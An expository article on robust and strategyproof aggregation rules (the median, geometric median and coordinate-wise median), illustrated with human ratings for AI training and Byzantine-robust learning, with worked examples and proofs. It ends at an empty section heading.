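# Robust and strategyproof aggregation: the median, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median

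## Two tests for a rule that combines reports

An aggregation rule turns several people's reports into one outcome. The reports can be votes in an election, judges' scores for a dive, or the places where a town's residents want a library built. Statisticians, who worry about bad data, call a rule robust if a minority of wild reports cannot move the outcome arbitrarily far. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying in their report. Both fields arrived at the median as a natural candidate, but in more than one dimension "the median" can mean several things, and the choice among them matters.

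Both worries arise when a company trains an AI model on human ratings. Suppose the company asks raters to score one of the model's answers for helpfulness and for caution. Each rater's report is then a pair of numbers such as (4, 1), which is a point in the plane. The company combines the pairs into a single pair and uses it to train the model. In a similar real project, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three annotators score each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The researchers then trained a reward model, a network that scores new answers, to output all five numbers. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), four annotators scored answers for safety and helpfulness, but those scores were used to compare existing models.

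In a talk on their dataset, Wang and colleagues explained why they did not simply combine scores by taking their mean, the ordinary average. When five annotators give an answer 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, the mean is 0.8, a score that none of them gave. So they averaged only the three scores that agreed most, which are all zeros here. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, did the same for a later dataset with more than 6,400 annotators. Whether they should discard the 4 depends on why the fifth annotator gave it.

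### Noisy, Byzantine and strategic raters

A noisy rater tries to report honestly but sometimes makes mistakes, perhaps from being tired or reading the answer too fast. If the mistakes fall on both sides of the truth, they tend to cancel, and the mean is a sensible rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that the usual methods of training on human feedback assume this kind of error, treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of a common truth. But people also disagree sincerely, and the lone 4 may be exactly what that annotator thinks. When raters sincerely disagree, combining their scores is more like holding a vote than taking a measurement.

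A Byzantine rater may report anything, for any reason. The term comes from distributed computing. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) traces it to a 1982 paper by Lamport and colleagues and applies it to participants who sabotage a computation "either intentionally or inadvertently". Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, list stalled processes and skewed data samples among the ordinary causes. Their proofs nevertheless assume the worst case, in which Byzantine participants know the rule, see what everybody else has submitted, and can collude. A guarantee that holds against such opponents also covers broken software and careless clicking.

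A strategic rater has a target, the outcome they would most like to see, and misreports only when doing so brings the result closer to it. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, have in mind activists, companies and politicians who want a recommendation algorithm to promote their views. Unlike Byzantine raters, strategic raters never knowingly send a report that leaves them worse off, but there may be far more of them. Work on Byzantine learning usually assumes an honest majority, whereas El-Mhamdi and colleagues think it more realistic to assume that every user is trying to pull the result toward their own target.

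One person can be both noisy and strategic. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models labelers who compare pairs of answers. Each labeler chooses which preferences, true or false, to base their labels on, and the labels also contain random error.

### What the tests require

Whether a rater gains by lying depends on the rater's preferences. When the outcome is a single number, the standard assumption is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that on each side of the target, a rater prefers outcomes closer to it. A rater with target 3 prefers 2 to 1 and 4 to 5, but may rank 2 and 4 in either order. When the outcome has several coordinates, the simplest assumption is that preferences are Euclidean, meaning that a rater prefers whichever outcome is closer to the target in straight-line distance. A rater with target (4, 1)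 prefers (3, 1), at distance 1, to (4, 3), at distance 2.

This is a strong assumption. Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, points out that a rater's target then determines their entire ranking, so no rater can care more about caution than about helpfulness. But some restriction is necessary. If raters may rank the outcomes in any way, classical impossibility theorems show that very few rules are strategyproof other than letting one person decide.

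The formal definition of strategyproofness is short. Write f for the rule, t for a rater's target, and R for everyone else's reports. The rule is strategyproof if

‖t − f(t, R)‖ ≤ ‖t − f(b, R)‖

for every rater, every target t, every alternative report b and every R, where the bars stand for distance. The left side is how far the outcome lands from the target after an honest report, and the right side is the same distance after the report b. The words "every R" carry much of the weight. Honesty has to be a best choice whatever the others submit, so that a rater has no reason to spy on them or guess at their scores.

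The most common measure of robustness is the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted reports that can push the outcome arbitrarily far. Donoho and Huber gave a version for finite samples in 1983, which *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) restates. In this version, arbitrary reports are added to a set of good ones, and the breakdown point is the smallest share of arbitrary reports that can move the outcome without limit. On a line, according to *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017), the median has a breakdown point of one half. No rule does better if shifting all the reports by the same amount also shifts its outcome by that amount. The measure is coarse, because a minority may still be able to shift the outcome by a limited amount under a rule with a high breakdown point.

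A rule that returns (2, 2) whatever anybody submits passes both tests but is useless. It can never break down, as *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* notes of constant estimates in general, and nobody gains by lying under it. To exclude it, one can require unanimity, which means that if all the raters report the same point, that point is the outcome. Dictatorship, which copies the report of one designated rater, is unanimous and strategyproof, but it is not robust, because corrupting the dictator's report is enough to break it down. Many authors also require the rule to be anonymous, so that it ignores who submitted which report. Anonymity excludes dictatorship, but it also prevents the rule from giving extra weight to an experienced rater.

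### One picture for both tests

A rater's menu is the set of outcomes that the rater can produce by changing their own report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. Jia uses the term "menu", El-Mhamdi and colleagues call it the achievable set, and older work in economics calls it the "option set". *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) illustrates the idea with a yes-or-no vote, where a voter's menu contains both results if that voter can change the result, given how the others voted, and only one otherwise. Under a dictatorship, one person's menu contains every outcome and everybody else's contains one.

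In geometric terms, a rule is strategyproof exactly when an honest report always produces the point of the menu nearest to the rater's target. The menu contains everything the rater could obtain by lying, so if the honest outcome is the nearest point, no lie can improve on it. If some other point is nearer, the rater gains by submitting the report that leads there. It follows, as Jia proves, that under a strategyproof rule a rater can get any item on the menu by reporting it. If some report leads to the outcome y, a rater whose target is y could use that report to get exactly y, so the honest report y must also produce y.

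*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for AI models that affect many people, with a participant's satisfaction measured by a weighted sum of the model's effects rather than by distance to a target. A training procedure is strategyproof exactly when it amounts to offering each participant a menu of possible model behaviors, which the participant's own report cannot enlarge, and deploying that participant's favorite. This is hard because there is only one model, so its behavior has to be every participant's favorite from their own menu.

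Robustness concerns the size of each rater's menu, the set of outcomes they can reach by changing their report. If one rater's menu is unbounded, a single corrupted report can move the outcome arbitrarily far, and with n raters the breakdown point falls to 1/n, the lowest possible value. Jia calls the opposite condition bounded individual influence, meaning that each rater's menu fits within a finite region, though that region may depend on what the others reported. For a higher breakdown point, the outcomes a minority could reach by acting together must also stay within a finite region.

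### Why the mean fails

Suppose three raters score an answer on helpfulness and caution, with no limits on the scale for now. Two of them report (2, 4) and (3, 4). The third has the target (4, 1) and reports it honestly. The mean is (3, 3), which is about 2.24 from that target. If the third rater reports (7, −5) instead, the helpfulness scores add up to 12 and the caution scores to 3, so the mean is (4, 1), the third rater's target.

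The third rater can produce any outcome u, not just (4, 1), by multiplying u by three and subtracting the other two reports. For example, submitting (2995, −3008) produces (1000, −1000). The menu is therefore the whole plane. Because it is unbounded, one report in three is enough for breakdown, or one in n with n raters. The nearest point on the menu to any target is the target itself, but an honest report gives the third rater (3, 3) instead of (4, 1), so the mean fails both tests. Blanchard and colleagues use the same arithmetic to prove that one participant can force any outcome, in any number of dimensions, under every weighted sum with nonzero weights, so reweighting the raters does not help unless one already knows whom to ignore.

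Real rating scales are bounded, which makes the first failure less severe. If scores must lie between 0 and 4, the third rater can move the mean only within a rectangle, with helpfulness from about 1.67 to 3 and caution from about 2.67 to 4. Among 1,000 raters, one person could move each mean score by at most 0.004. Since no one can move the mean arbitrarily far on a bounded scale, statisticians adapt the definition of breakdown to the range. Raters still have an incentive to lie, however. With the same two colleagues, the rater who wants (4, 1) does better by reporting (4, 0), which moves the mean from (3, 3) to (3, 2.67). One such exaggeration has little effect in a large panel, but the combined effect is significant if a tenth of the panel exaggerates in the same direction.

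### Rules that pass only one test

A cautious company might take the lowest caution score as the group's score, so that the most worried rater decides. If the lowest score among the others is 3, a rater's menu consists of 3 and everything below it. A rater with target 1 can get it by reporting 1. A rater with target 4 cannot raise the outcome above 3, and reporting 4 honestly leaves it there, at the nearest available point. The rule is therefore strategyproof. It is also anonymous and unanimous. But if the scale has no floor, a single rater can lower the outcome without limit, which is why Jia uses the minimum as an example of unlimited individual influence.

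Keeping the three closest scores out of five and averaging them, as HelpSteer2 does, has the opposite strengths. Suppose at most two of the five scores are wild. The rule could always keep the three honest scores, so the trio it does keep is no more spread out than they are, and it must include at least one honest score. The outcome therefore stays near something an honest rater said. Now suppose four raters report 0, 1, 2 and 2, and the fifth has the target 4. If the fifth rater honestly reports 4, the closest trio is 1, 2 and 2, and the outcome is about 1.67. If the fifth rater reports 2 instead, the closest trio is 2, 2 and 2, and the outcome rises to 2, which is closer to the target. The rater gains by reporting a score less extreme than the target, so a filter that looks for outliers would not catch the lie. A rater working alone would have to guess the other scores to find this lie,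 but strategyproofness requires that lying not help even a rater who guesses them perfectly.

Two generalizations of the median are the main candidates for doing better. The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of straight-line distances to all the reports. The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median separately in each coordinate, here helpfulness and caution. For the reports (2, 4), (3, 4) and the extreme (2995, −3008), both rules give (3, 4), one of the two moderate reports.

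When each rater gives a single score, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median both equal the ordinary median, which passes both tests. A rater whose target is on one side of the median can move it only by reporting a score on the other side, which moves it away from the target. When each rater gives two or more scores, the geometric median still withstands outliers, but a rater can sometimes bring it closer to their target with a well-chosen, moderate lie. The coordinate-wise median keeps honesty a best choice under Euclidean preferences but has other drawbacks. This raises the questions of when one rule can pass both tests and what a group of raters must accept in exchange.

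## The median on a line

Suppose five raters each score an answer for caution, and the company takes the median, which is the third-lowest score. Four of the raters report 2, 4, 7 and 9. The fifth rater's menu, the set of outcomes they can bring about, is then the interval from 4 to 7. Any report inside that interval becomes the outcome, because two of the other reports lie below it and two above. A report higher than 7 makes the outcome 7, and a report lower than 4 makes it 4.

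If the fifth rater's target is 8, an honest report gives a median of 7. Reporting 9 or 900 also gives 7, and any report under 7 lowers the median, moving it further from the target. The rater cannot get 8, but an honest report gives the best outcome available.

### Why no lie helps

The same reasoning works for any odd number of raters. With 2k + 1 raters, each of them faces 2k reports from the others. Write L and U for the two middle ones, the kth-lowest and the next one up. If the remaining rater reports b, the outcome is

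f(b) = min{U, max{b, L}}.

The rule clips b to the interval from L to U, meaning that it leaves b unchanged if b is inside the interval and otherwise moves it to the nearer end. As Weymark (2011) points out in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, f(b) is the median of L, b and U.

Strategyproofness follows. If the target lies between L and U, an honest report produces the target. If the target lies above U, an honest report produces U, which a rater with single-peaked preferences likes best because everything else on the menu is lower. Likewise, if the target lies below L, an honest report produces L, the best available outcome. The argument does not require comparing outcomes above the target with outcomes below it, so it does not matter whether a rater with target 5 would rather have 4 or 6. The company therefore needs to ask only for each rater's favorite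 score.

Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, start from a condition that is equivalent to strategyproofness for every rule on a line. If the outcome lies above a rater's report, no other report from that rater can lower it, and if it lies below, none can raise it. Economists call such a rule uncompromising. If a rater who reported below the outcome could lower it by changing their report, they would gain from doing so under some single-peaked preference, and the rule would not be strategyproof. The condition also implies that changing one report moves the outcome by at most the size of the change, so a rater who enters 6 instead of 5 by mistake shifts the result by at most one point.

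Strategyproofness guarantees that a rater can't gain by lying, but not that the reports are honest. The rater who wants 8 can report 900 out of irritation without changing the outcome. A company that reuses the individual scores for another purpose should not assume that each one is sincere.

Collusion does not help either. Suppose the honest outcome is m, and a coalition misreports to push it higher, to the benefit of every member. Each member's target must be above m, because a rater whose target is m or lower dislikes any increase. But at least k + 1 of the honest reports are at or below m, and they all come from raters outside the coalition. Those reports stay the same, so the median cannot exceed m. The same argument rules out pushing the outcome down. The median is therefore group strategyproof for coalitions of any size.

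### Why the breakdown point is one half

Byzantine raters may misreport even when they gain nothing, so they require a separate argument. If two of five reports are corrupt, the median still lies within the range of the three honest ones. A report above all three honest reports would be at least the fourth-lowest, but the median is the third-lowest. The same argument, counting from the top, rules out a report below all three. Three corrupt reports are enough for breakdown, since if three raters all report a million, the median is a million.

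With 2k + 1 raters, breaking the median takes k + 1 corrupt reports. That is 3 of 5, or 51 of 101, and the share approaches one half as the panel grows. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, also use the smallest share that breaks the estimator. Some authors instead use the largest share that does not break it. The lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) do this and give 2/5 and 50/101, which approach one half from below.

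The lecture notes prove by contradiction the previous section's claim that no rule does better if shifting all the reports shifts its outcome by the same amount. For example, suppose the honest reports are 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, and some rule could withstand three corrupt reports out of six. Its outcome would then stay within some fixed distance M of zero, whichever three reports were corrupted. Adding a large number λ to each of the last three reports gives the same set as subtracting λ from each of the first three, except for a shift of λ. The two outcomes must therefore differ by exactly λ. But both lie within M of zero, so they can differ by at most 2M, which is a contradiction if λ is larger than 2M. When half of the reports are in one cluster and half are in another far away, such a rule cannot identify the honest cluster.

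### Even numbers and phantom votes

With an even number of raters, there are two middle reports, and the usual convention is to average them. This keeps the rule robust but lets a rater benefit from lying. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the smallest example. Two raters have targets 0 and 1, so honest reports give 0.5. If the first rater reports −1 instead, the average is 0, which is that rater's target.

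Averaging the two middle reports brings back, on a small scale, the mean's incentive to exaggerate. Suppose three of four raters report 2, 4 and 7, and the fourth rater's target is 5. If the fourth rater reports 5, the middle reports are 4 and 5, and the outcome is 4.5. For any report b from the fourth rater between 2 and 7, the outcome is (b + 4)/2, so the rater can get 5 by reporting 6.

One remedy is to always take the lower of the two middle reports, or always the higher. The choice must not depend on the reports, because a rule that sometimes picks the lower and sometimes the higher may not be strategyproof (Nakada and Yoshimura, 2026, *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*). Duncan Black, who studied the median as a voting rule in 1948, let one designated person break ties, which gives up anonymity.

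In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin found a more general remedy: adding fixed votes that belong to no rater, later called phantom votes. In the example with two raters, suppose there is one phantom vote at 0.5. Honest reports of 0 and 1 still give 0.5. If the first rater reports −1 instead of 0, the result is still 0.5, the median of −1, 0.5 and 1, so the lie no longer changes the result. A phantom vote at the bottom of the scale selects the lower of two middle reports, and one at the top selects the higher.

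Moulin also proved that phantom votes account for every reasonable strategyproof rule on a line. Call a rule efficient if it never picks an outcome when every rater would prefer some other one. On a line, this means that the outcome always lies between the lowest and the highest target. Moulin's theorem concerns rules for n raters with single-peaked preferences. Such a rule is anonymous, efficient and strategyproof exactly when there are n − 1 fixed values α₁, …, αₙ₋₁ such that

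f(x₁, …, xₙ) = median(x₁, …, xₙ, α₁, …, αₙ₋₁),

where x₁, …, xₙ are the reports. The enlarged list has 2n − 1 entries, an odd number, so there is never a tie. Moulin originally considered only rules that look at each rater's favorite outcome and nothing else. According to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey, later authors showed that this assumption is unnecessary.

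On a scale from 0 to 10, the phantom value αᵢ is the outcome when i raters report 10 and all the others report 0. Suppose that for some set of reports, the outcome z is not one of the reports. Because the rule is uncompromising, moving every report below z down to 0 and every report above z up to 10 does not change the outcome. So z must equal αᵢ, where i is the number of raters who reported more than z. Every outcome is therefore either somebody's report or one of the phantom values. To choose a rule, a company only has to decide the outcome αᵢ for each i.

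When five raters split between the two ends of a 0-to-10 scale, the ordinary median is the majority's rating. Its two phantom votes at each end cancel out. Spacing the phantoms evenly, at 2, 4, 6 and 8, brings the result closer to the mean. If three raters report 0 and two report 10, the ordinary median is 0, while the evenly spaced phantoms give 4, the same as the mean. Jennings and colleagues prove that even spacing is the only strategyproof way to match the mean in every such split.

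Without the efficiency requirement, the theorem allows n + 1 phantoms instead of n − 1, if the possible outcomes form an interval. The phantoms then outnumber the raters, so putting them all at one value gives a constant rule. Weymark adds that all these results also hold for group strategyproofness, because it is equivalent to strategyproofness on a line with single-peaked preferences.

### A robust rule that rewards lying

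Figure-skating competitions have long dropped the highest and lowest scores and averaged the rest, and banks have used a similar method to compute benchmark interest rates. Statisticians call this a trimmed mean. With five reports, one corrupt report cannot move the outcome outside the range of the honest ones, because the rule drops it unless it lies between two honest reports. Two corrupt reports can if both are very high or both are very low, because the rule drops only one of them. The breakdown point is therefore 2/5, compared with 1/5 for the mean.

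Let the other four raters report 2, 4, 7 and 9 again, and let the fifth have the target 5. If the fifth rater reports 5 honestly, the rule drops 2 and 9 and averages 4, 5 and 7, which gives 5.33. If the fifth rater reports 4 instead, the rule averages 4, 4 and 7, which gives 5. The false report matches another rater's score and is well inside the range, so trimming does not remove it. The fifth rater's menu runs from 4.33 to 6.67. The rule is robust because this menu is bounded, but the honest report does not pick the point on the menu nearest the target.

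Raters misreport by much more when they all adjust to one another. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, look for sets of reports where no group of raters would benefit from changing their reports together. They find that under a trimmed mean, every rater whose target is below the outcome then reports the bottom of the scale, and every rater whose target is above it reports the top. In one of their examples, five raters have targets of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first three report 0, the last two report 1, and the trimmed mean is 0.33.

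Each of these strategic outcomes equals the median of the raters' honest ratings and a set of phantom votes. For five raters, the phantoms are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the plain mean, and at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for the trimmed mean. A company could therefore get the same outcomes by using the phantom votes openly, and nobody would need to exaggerate.

Louis and colleagues also tested this in a laboratory with 135 students. Groups of five chose a whole number from 1 to 100, and each student earned more the closer the group's choice was to their own assigned target. On average, the outcome was about 17 points from the middle target under the mean, 13 under the trimmed mean and 2 under the median. Most reports under the mean and the trimmed mean were at one end of the scale, while students using the median exaggerated much less. Manipulation was easier because the students knew one another's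 targets and could watch the reports change as they voted. Strategyproofness is supposed to hold even under these conditions.

### A truthful rule that one report can break

As the previous section showed, taking the lowest report is strategyproof, yet a single report can lower the outcome without limit. If the other raters report 2, 4, 7 and 9, a strategic rater with target 5 has no reason to push the outcome below 2, but a Byzantine rater can make it −1,000 by reporting −1,000. The rule belongs to Moulin's family, with all n − 1 phantoms at the bottom of the scale.

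Taking the second-lowest or third-lowest report is also strategyproof. The lecture notes prove that the jth-lowest of n reports withstands j − 1 or n − j corrupt reports, whichever is smaller. The median therefore withstands the most. For five raters on an unlimited scale, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule for five raters | Strategyproof? | Corrupt reports that suffice for breakdown |
|---|---|---|
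| Mean | No | 1 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | No | 2 |
| Lowest report | Yes | 1 |
| Second-lowest report | Yes | 2 |
| Median | Yes | 3 |
| Median with four phantom votes at 5 | Yes | 5 |

The last rule is strategyproof, like the median, and harder to break. It returns 5 unless all five reports lie on the same side of 5, in which case it returns the report closest to 5. The limit of one half on the breakdown point does not apply to this rule because shifting the reports does not shift the phantoms. But if four raters report 6 and one reports 4, the rule returns 5, although four of the five would prefer 6. Davies and Gather argue that comparing breakdown points is useful only among rules whose outcomes move with the reports under shifts or similar changes of scale, and this example supports their argument.

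The ordinary median never loses a majority vote in this way when the number of raters is odd. In a vote between the median and any higher number, everyone whose target is at or below the median prefers the median, and they are a majority. The same argument applies to any lower number. Nakada and Yoshimura use this fact to characterize the median without assuming strategyproofness. They show that it is the only efficient rule that meets two conditions. The outcome must never lose a majority vote to an alternative the rule rejected, whatever single-peaked preferences lie behind the reported targets, and it must stay the same when the highest and lowest reports change but remain the highest and lowest.

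### What the proofs rely on

The proof of strategyproofness assumes that raters care only about the outcome, not about how much they moved it. It also assumes that moving the outcome further from a rater's favorite score, in either direction, makes it worse for them. Suppose a rater's favorite score is 8, but they prefer 4 to 7 because they think caution is worth having only in full. If the others report 2, 4, 7 and 9, the median is 7 when this rater honestly reports 8 and 4 when they report 4, so they do better by misreporting. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) notes that real voters need not have single-peaked preferences, and studies how much a voter must know about the others to manipulate such rules without risk.

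Some preferences are the reverse of single-peaked. When a town must place a polluting factory along a road, each resident has a worst location and prefers other locations more the farther they are from it. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* reports that strategyproof rules for such preferences can choose between at most two locations.

The breakdown argument does not depend on preferences, so the median stays robust even when it is no longer strategyproof. But both arguments need an order on the outcomes, because they count the reports below and above a point. Pairs of scores have no such order, since neither (4, 1) nor (1, 4) is the lower of the two. The coordinate-wise median orders each coordinate separately. The geometric median instead uses the fact that the ordinary median minimizes the total distance to the reports, a property that extends directly to the plane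 because distance is defined there too.

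## How the geometric median resists outliers

Suppose four raters score an answer for helpfulness and caution, with no limits on the scale, and report (2, 1), (2, 3), (1, 2) and (102, 2). The mean is (26.75, 2), far from all four reports. The geometric median, which minimizes the total distance to the reports, is (2, 2). It would still be (2, 2) if the fourth rater had reported (3, 2) or (1002, 2).

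The geometric median behaves as if each report pulled the outcome toward itself with one unit of force, however far away it lies. At (2, 2), the first report pulls toward less caution and the second toward more, while the third pulls toward less helpfulness and the fourth toward more. The four pulls cancel, so the outcome stays there. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe this as a fairness principle, "one voter, one vote with a unit force".

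### One unit of force per report

The picture follows from calculus. If the outcome moves a small step straight away from a report, its distance from that report grows by exactly the length of the step, whether the report is 1 or 1,000 points away. The gradient of the distance is therefore an arrow of length one. At the point g where the total distance is smallest, these arrows sum to zero:

Σ (xᵢ − g) / ‖xᵢ − g‖ = 0,

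where x₁, …, xₙ are the reports. The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances instead, and the gradient of a squared distance grows with the distance. Under the mean, the report (102, 2) pulls on the point (2, 2) a hundred times as hard as the report (1, 2) does.

The formula doesn't cover the case where g coincides with a report, because that report then has no direction to pull in. In this case, the report can supply a force of up to one unit in whatever direction balance requires. So a report holds the outcome in place if the other pulls add up to at most one unit. In the earlier example, the reports (2, 4), (3, 4) and (2995, −3008) had the geometric median (3, 4) because the other two pulls at that point add up to about 0.77 units.

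Three unit pulls cancel only when they are 120 degrees apart. So if three reports form a triangle whose angles are all less than 120 degrees, the geometric median is the point from which the corners lie 120 degrees apart. If one angle is 120 degrees or more, the geometric median is the report at that corner. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the geometric median is unique unless all the reports lie on one line. When an even number of reports lie on a line, any point between the two middle ones is a balance point, which is the tie described in the previous section.

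### Why a minority cannot carry it away

Suppose that f of the n reports are corrupt and that the n − f honest ones all lie within a distance r of some point c. If the corrupt reports are a minority, the geometric median cannot be arbitrarily far from c. Seen from a point very far from c, the honest reports all lie in nearly the same direction, so their pulls add up to almost n − f units toward c. The corrupt reports can pull the other way with at most f units, which is too little to cancel the honest pull, so that point cannot be the geometric median.

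The same argument gives an exact limit. Let D be the distance from the outcome to c, and suppose D is larger than r. Seen from the outcome, an honest report lies off the direction of c by an angle whose sine is at most r/D. Each honest report therefore pulls toward c with a force of at least √(1 − r²/D²). For the forces to balance, (n − f)√(1 − r²/D²) can be at most f, and solving for D gives

D ≤ r (n − f) / √(n(n − 2f)).

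*RoPoLL* (2026), which applies the geometric median to panels of AI judges, derives the same limit and gives an arrangement of reports that reaches it. With ten reports, two corrupt ones can pull the outcome no farther than 1.03r from c, and four can pull it no farther than 1.34r. With 50 corrupt reports out of 101, the limit is about 5.1r.

The protection ends when half the reports are corrupt. If n/2 corrupt reports all name the same distant point, they can hold the outcome there with n/2 units of force, and the honest reports cannot pull harder than that. The breakdown point is therefore one half, as for the median on a line. *A generalized spatial sign covariance matrix* (2018) credits this result to a 1991 paper by Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw. *A data-based notion of quantiles on Hadamard spaces* (2025) corrects a detail in the 1991 paper, which did not account for ties. Suppose two raters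 report numbers, and the rule breaks ties by taking the balance point nearest zero. If one report is corrupt, it cannot move the outcome further from zero than the honest report is. Even with this correction, the breakdown point approaches one half as the panel grows.

### Where the outcome can land

The geometric median always lies in the convex hull of the reports, which in the plane is the region that a rubber band stretched around them would enclose. If it lay outside, a line would separate it from every report. Every pull would then be partly toward that line, so the pulls could not cancel.

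But this hull includes the corrupt reports, so the outcome can fall outside the hull of the honest ones. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that works with 31 raters. Suppose 11 report (0, 0), 10 report (4, 0) and 10 report (0, 4). The geometric median is about (0.68, 0.68). If the last ten raters are Byzantine, every honest rater gave a caution score of 0, but the outcome's caution score is about 0.68.

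Cambus and colleagues explain that a rule for reports with d coordinates can guarantee an output inside the convex hull of the honest reports only if fewer than n/(d + 1) of the n reports are corrupt. With five attributes per answer, as in HelpSteer2, that means fewer than a sixth of the reports. The geometric median guarantees only an output near the honest reports, but it does so as long as the corrupt reports are a minority.

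The outcome also does not depend on the direction of the axes, because rotating all the reports leaves the distances between them unchanged and the geometric median rotates with them. This is useful when the coordinates have no individual meaning, like the millions of parameters in a neural network. But the outcome does depend on the units, as *The Asymptotic Properties of the One-Sample Spatial Rank Methods* (2023) points out. Suppose three raters report helpfulness and caution scores of (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1). The angle at (2, 1) is about 127 degrees, so the outcome is (2, 1). If the company records caution in tenths of a point, the third report becomes (2, 10), and the angle there shrinks to about 23 degrees. The outcome is now about (2, 1.15), or a caution score of only 0.12 in the old units. The company therefore has to decide how much caution is worth one point of helpfulness before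 using the rule.

### Computing it

In general, no simple formula gives the geometric median, but the balance equation suggests a method. Rearranged, it becomes

g = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/‖xᵢ − g‖.

The geometric median is thus a weighted mean in which each report's weight is one divided by its distance from the outcome. One cannot compute the weights without knowing the outcome, so the mathematician Endre Weiszfeld proposed in 1937 to guess it and then improve the guess:

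1. Start from any point, such as the mean.
2. Measure the distance from this point to each report.
3. Give each report a weight of one divided by its distance.
4. Take the weighted mean and return to step 2 with this new point, stopping when the point barely moves.

In the example with four raters, the mean is (26.75, 2). The reports are about 24.8, 24.8, 25.8 and 75.3 away from it, so the outlier gets about a third as much weight as each of the others. The weighted mean has a helpfulness score of 11.7. Further rounds of reweighting lower this to 5.3, 3.0, 2.3 and 2.1, approaching 2, while the caution score stays at 2 throughout.

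The method fails if a guess lands exactly on a report, since the weight would then be one divided by zero. Programmers usually avoid this by replacing very small distances with a small positive number. All the weights are positive, so every guess lies in the convex hull of the reports, as *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) notes. Stopping early therefore still gives an outcome within their range.

### Measuring the error

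The breakdown point is a coarse measure. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a finer one that has become standard in Byzantine machine learning. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for all reports x₁, …, xₙ and every set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − m‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − m‖² over the reports in S),

where m is the mean of the reports in S. If S is the set of honest reports, the left side is the squared distance from the outcome to the honest mean, and the average on the right is the honest reports' variance. The condition covers every possible S because the rule cannot know which reports are honest. A smaller κ is a stronger guarantee.

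For the geometric median, Allouah and colleagues prove that the condition holds with

κ = 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))².

The proof compares the total distance from g with the total distance from m. Let D now be the distance between g and m. An honest report at distance s from m is at least D − s from g, so moving from m to g increases the distance to that report by at least D − 2s. The same move reduces the distance to a corrupt report by at most D. Since g has the smallest total distance, the move cannot increase the total, so (n − f)D − fD is at most twice the sum of the honest distances s. Therefore D is at most 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) times the average honest distance from m. That average is at most the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so squaring the bound gives κ.

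With ten reports, two of them corrupt, κ is 4(1 + 2/6)², or about 7.1. Its square root is about 2.7, so the outcome can be up to about 2.7 times the honest reports' standard deviation away from their mean.

No rule can avoid all error. Suppose eight reports are 0 and two are 1. If the two ones are corrupt, the eight honest reports agree exactly and the outcome has to be 0. But if the ones are honest and two of the zeros are corrupt, the honest reports have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875, so the outcome 0 has a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the variance. Allouah and colleagues use this argument to show that κ is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule. For ten reports, the two formulas compare as follows.

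| Corrupt reports out of ten | κ proved for the geometric median | Error allowed, in honest standard deviations | Lowest κ possible for any rule | Error at that κ, in honest standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 36 | 6.0 | 2 | 1.41 |

The proved values may overstate the worst case. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define κ* as the smallest κ that works for a given rule. They show that the value proved for Krum, a rule that returns the report closest to its nearest neighbors, was too high, although researchers had believed it was tight. But some of the gap between the geometric median's κ and the lowest possible κ is real. Allouah and colleagues prove that the geometric median's κ is at least 1/3 whenever there is a corrupt report, even if it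 is one in a million, while the lowest possible κ shrinks toward zero as the share of corrupt reports does. According to a table by Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, the geometric median's κ is 1 when all the reports are honest, so even then it can be a full standard deviation from the mean.

That is a defect if the mean is the right answer and the raters are merely noisy. If they sincerely disagree, there is no special reason to consider the mean correct. In *MAC Advice for Facility Location Mechanism Design*, Barak, Gupta and Talgam-Cohen (2024) instead judge a location by its total distance to people's homes, a measure that does not involve the mean. Suppose a planner has a prediction of where each person lives, and a tenth of the predictions are arbitrarily wrong. If the planner builds at the geometric median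 of the predictions, the total distance to the true homes is at most 1.5 times the smallest possible. Residents cannot change the result by lying, because the planner uses predictions instead of reports.

### Use in distributed learning

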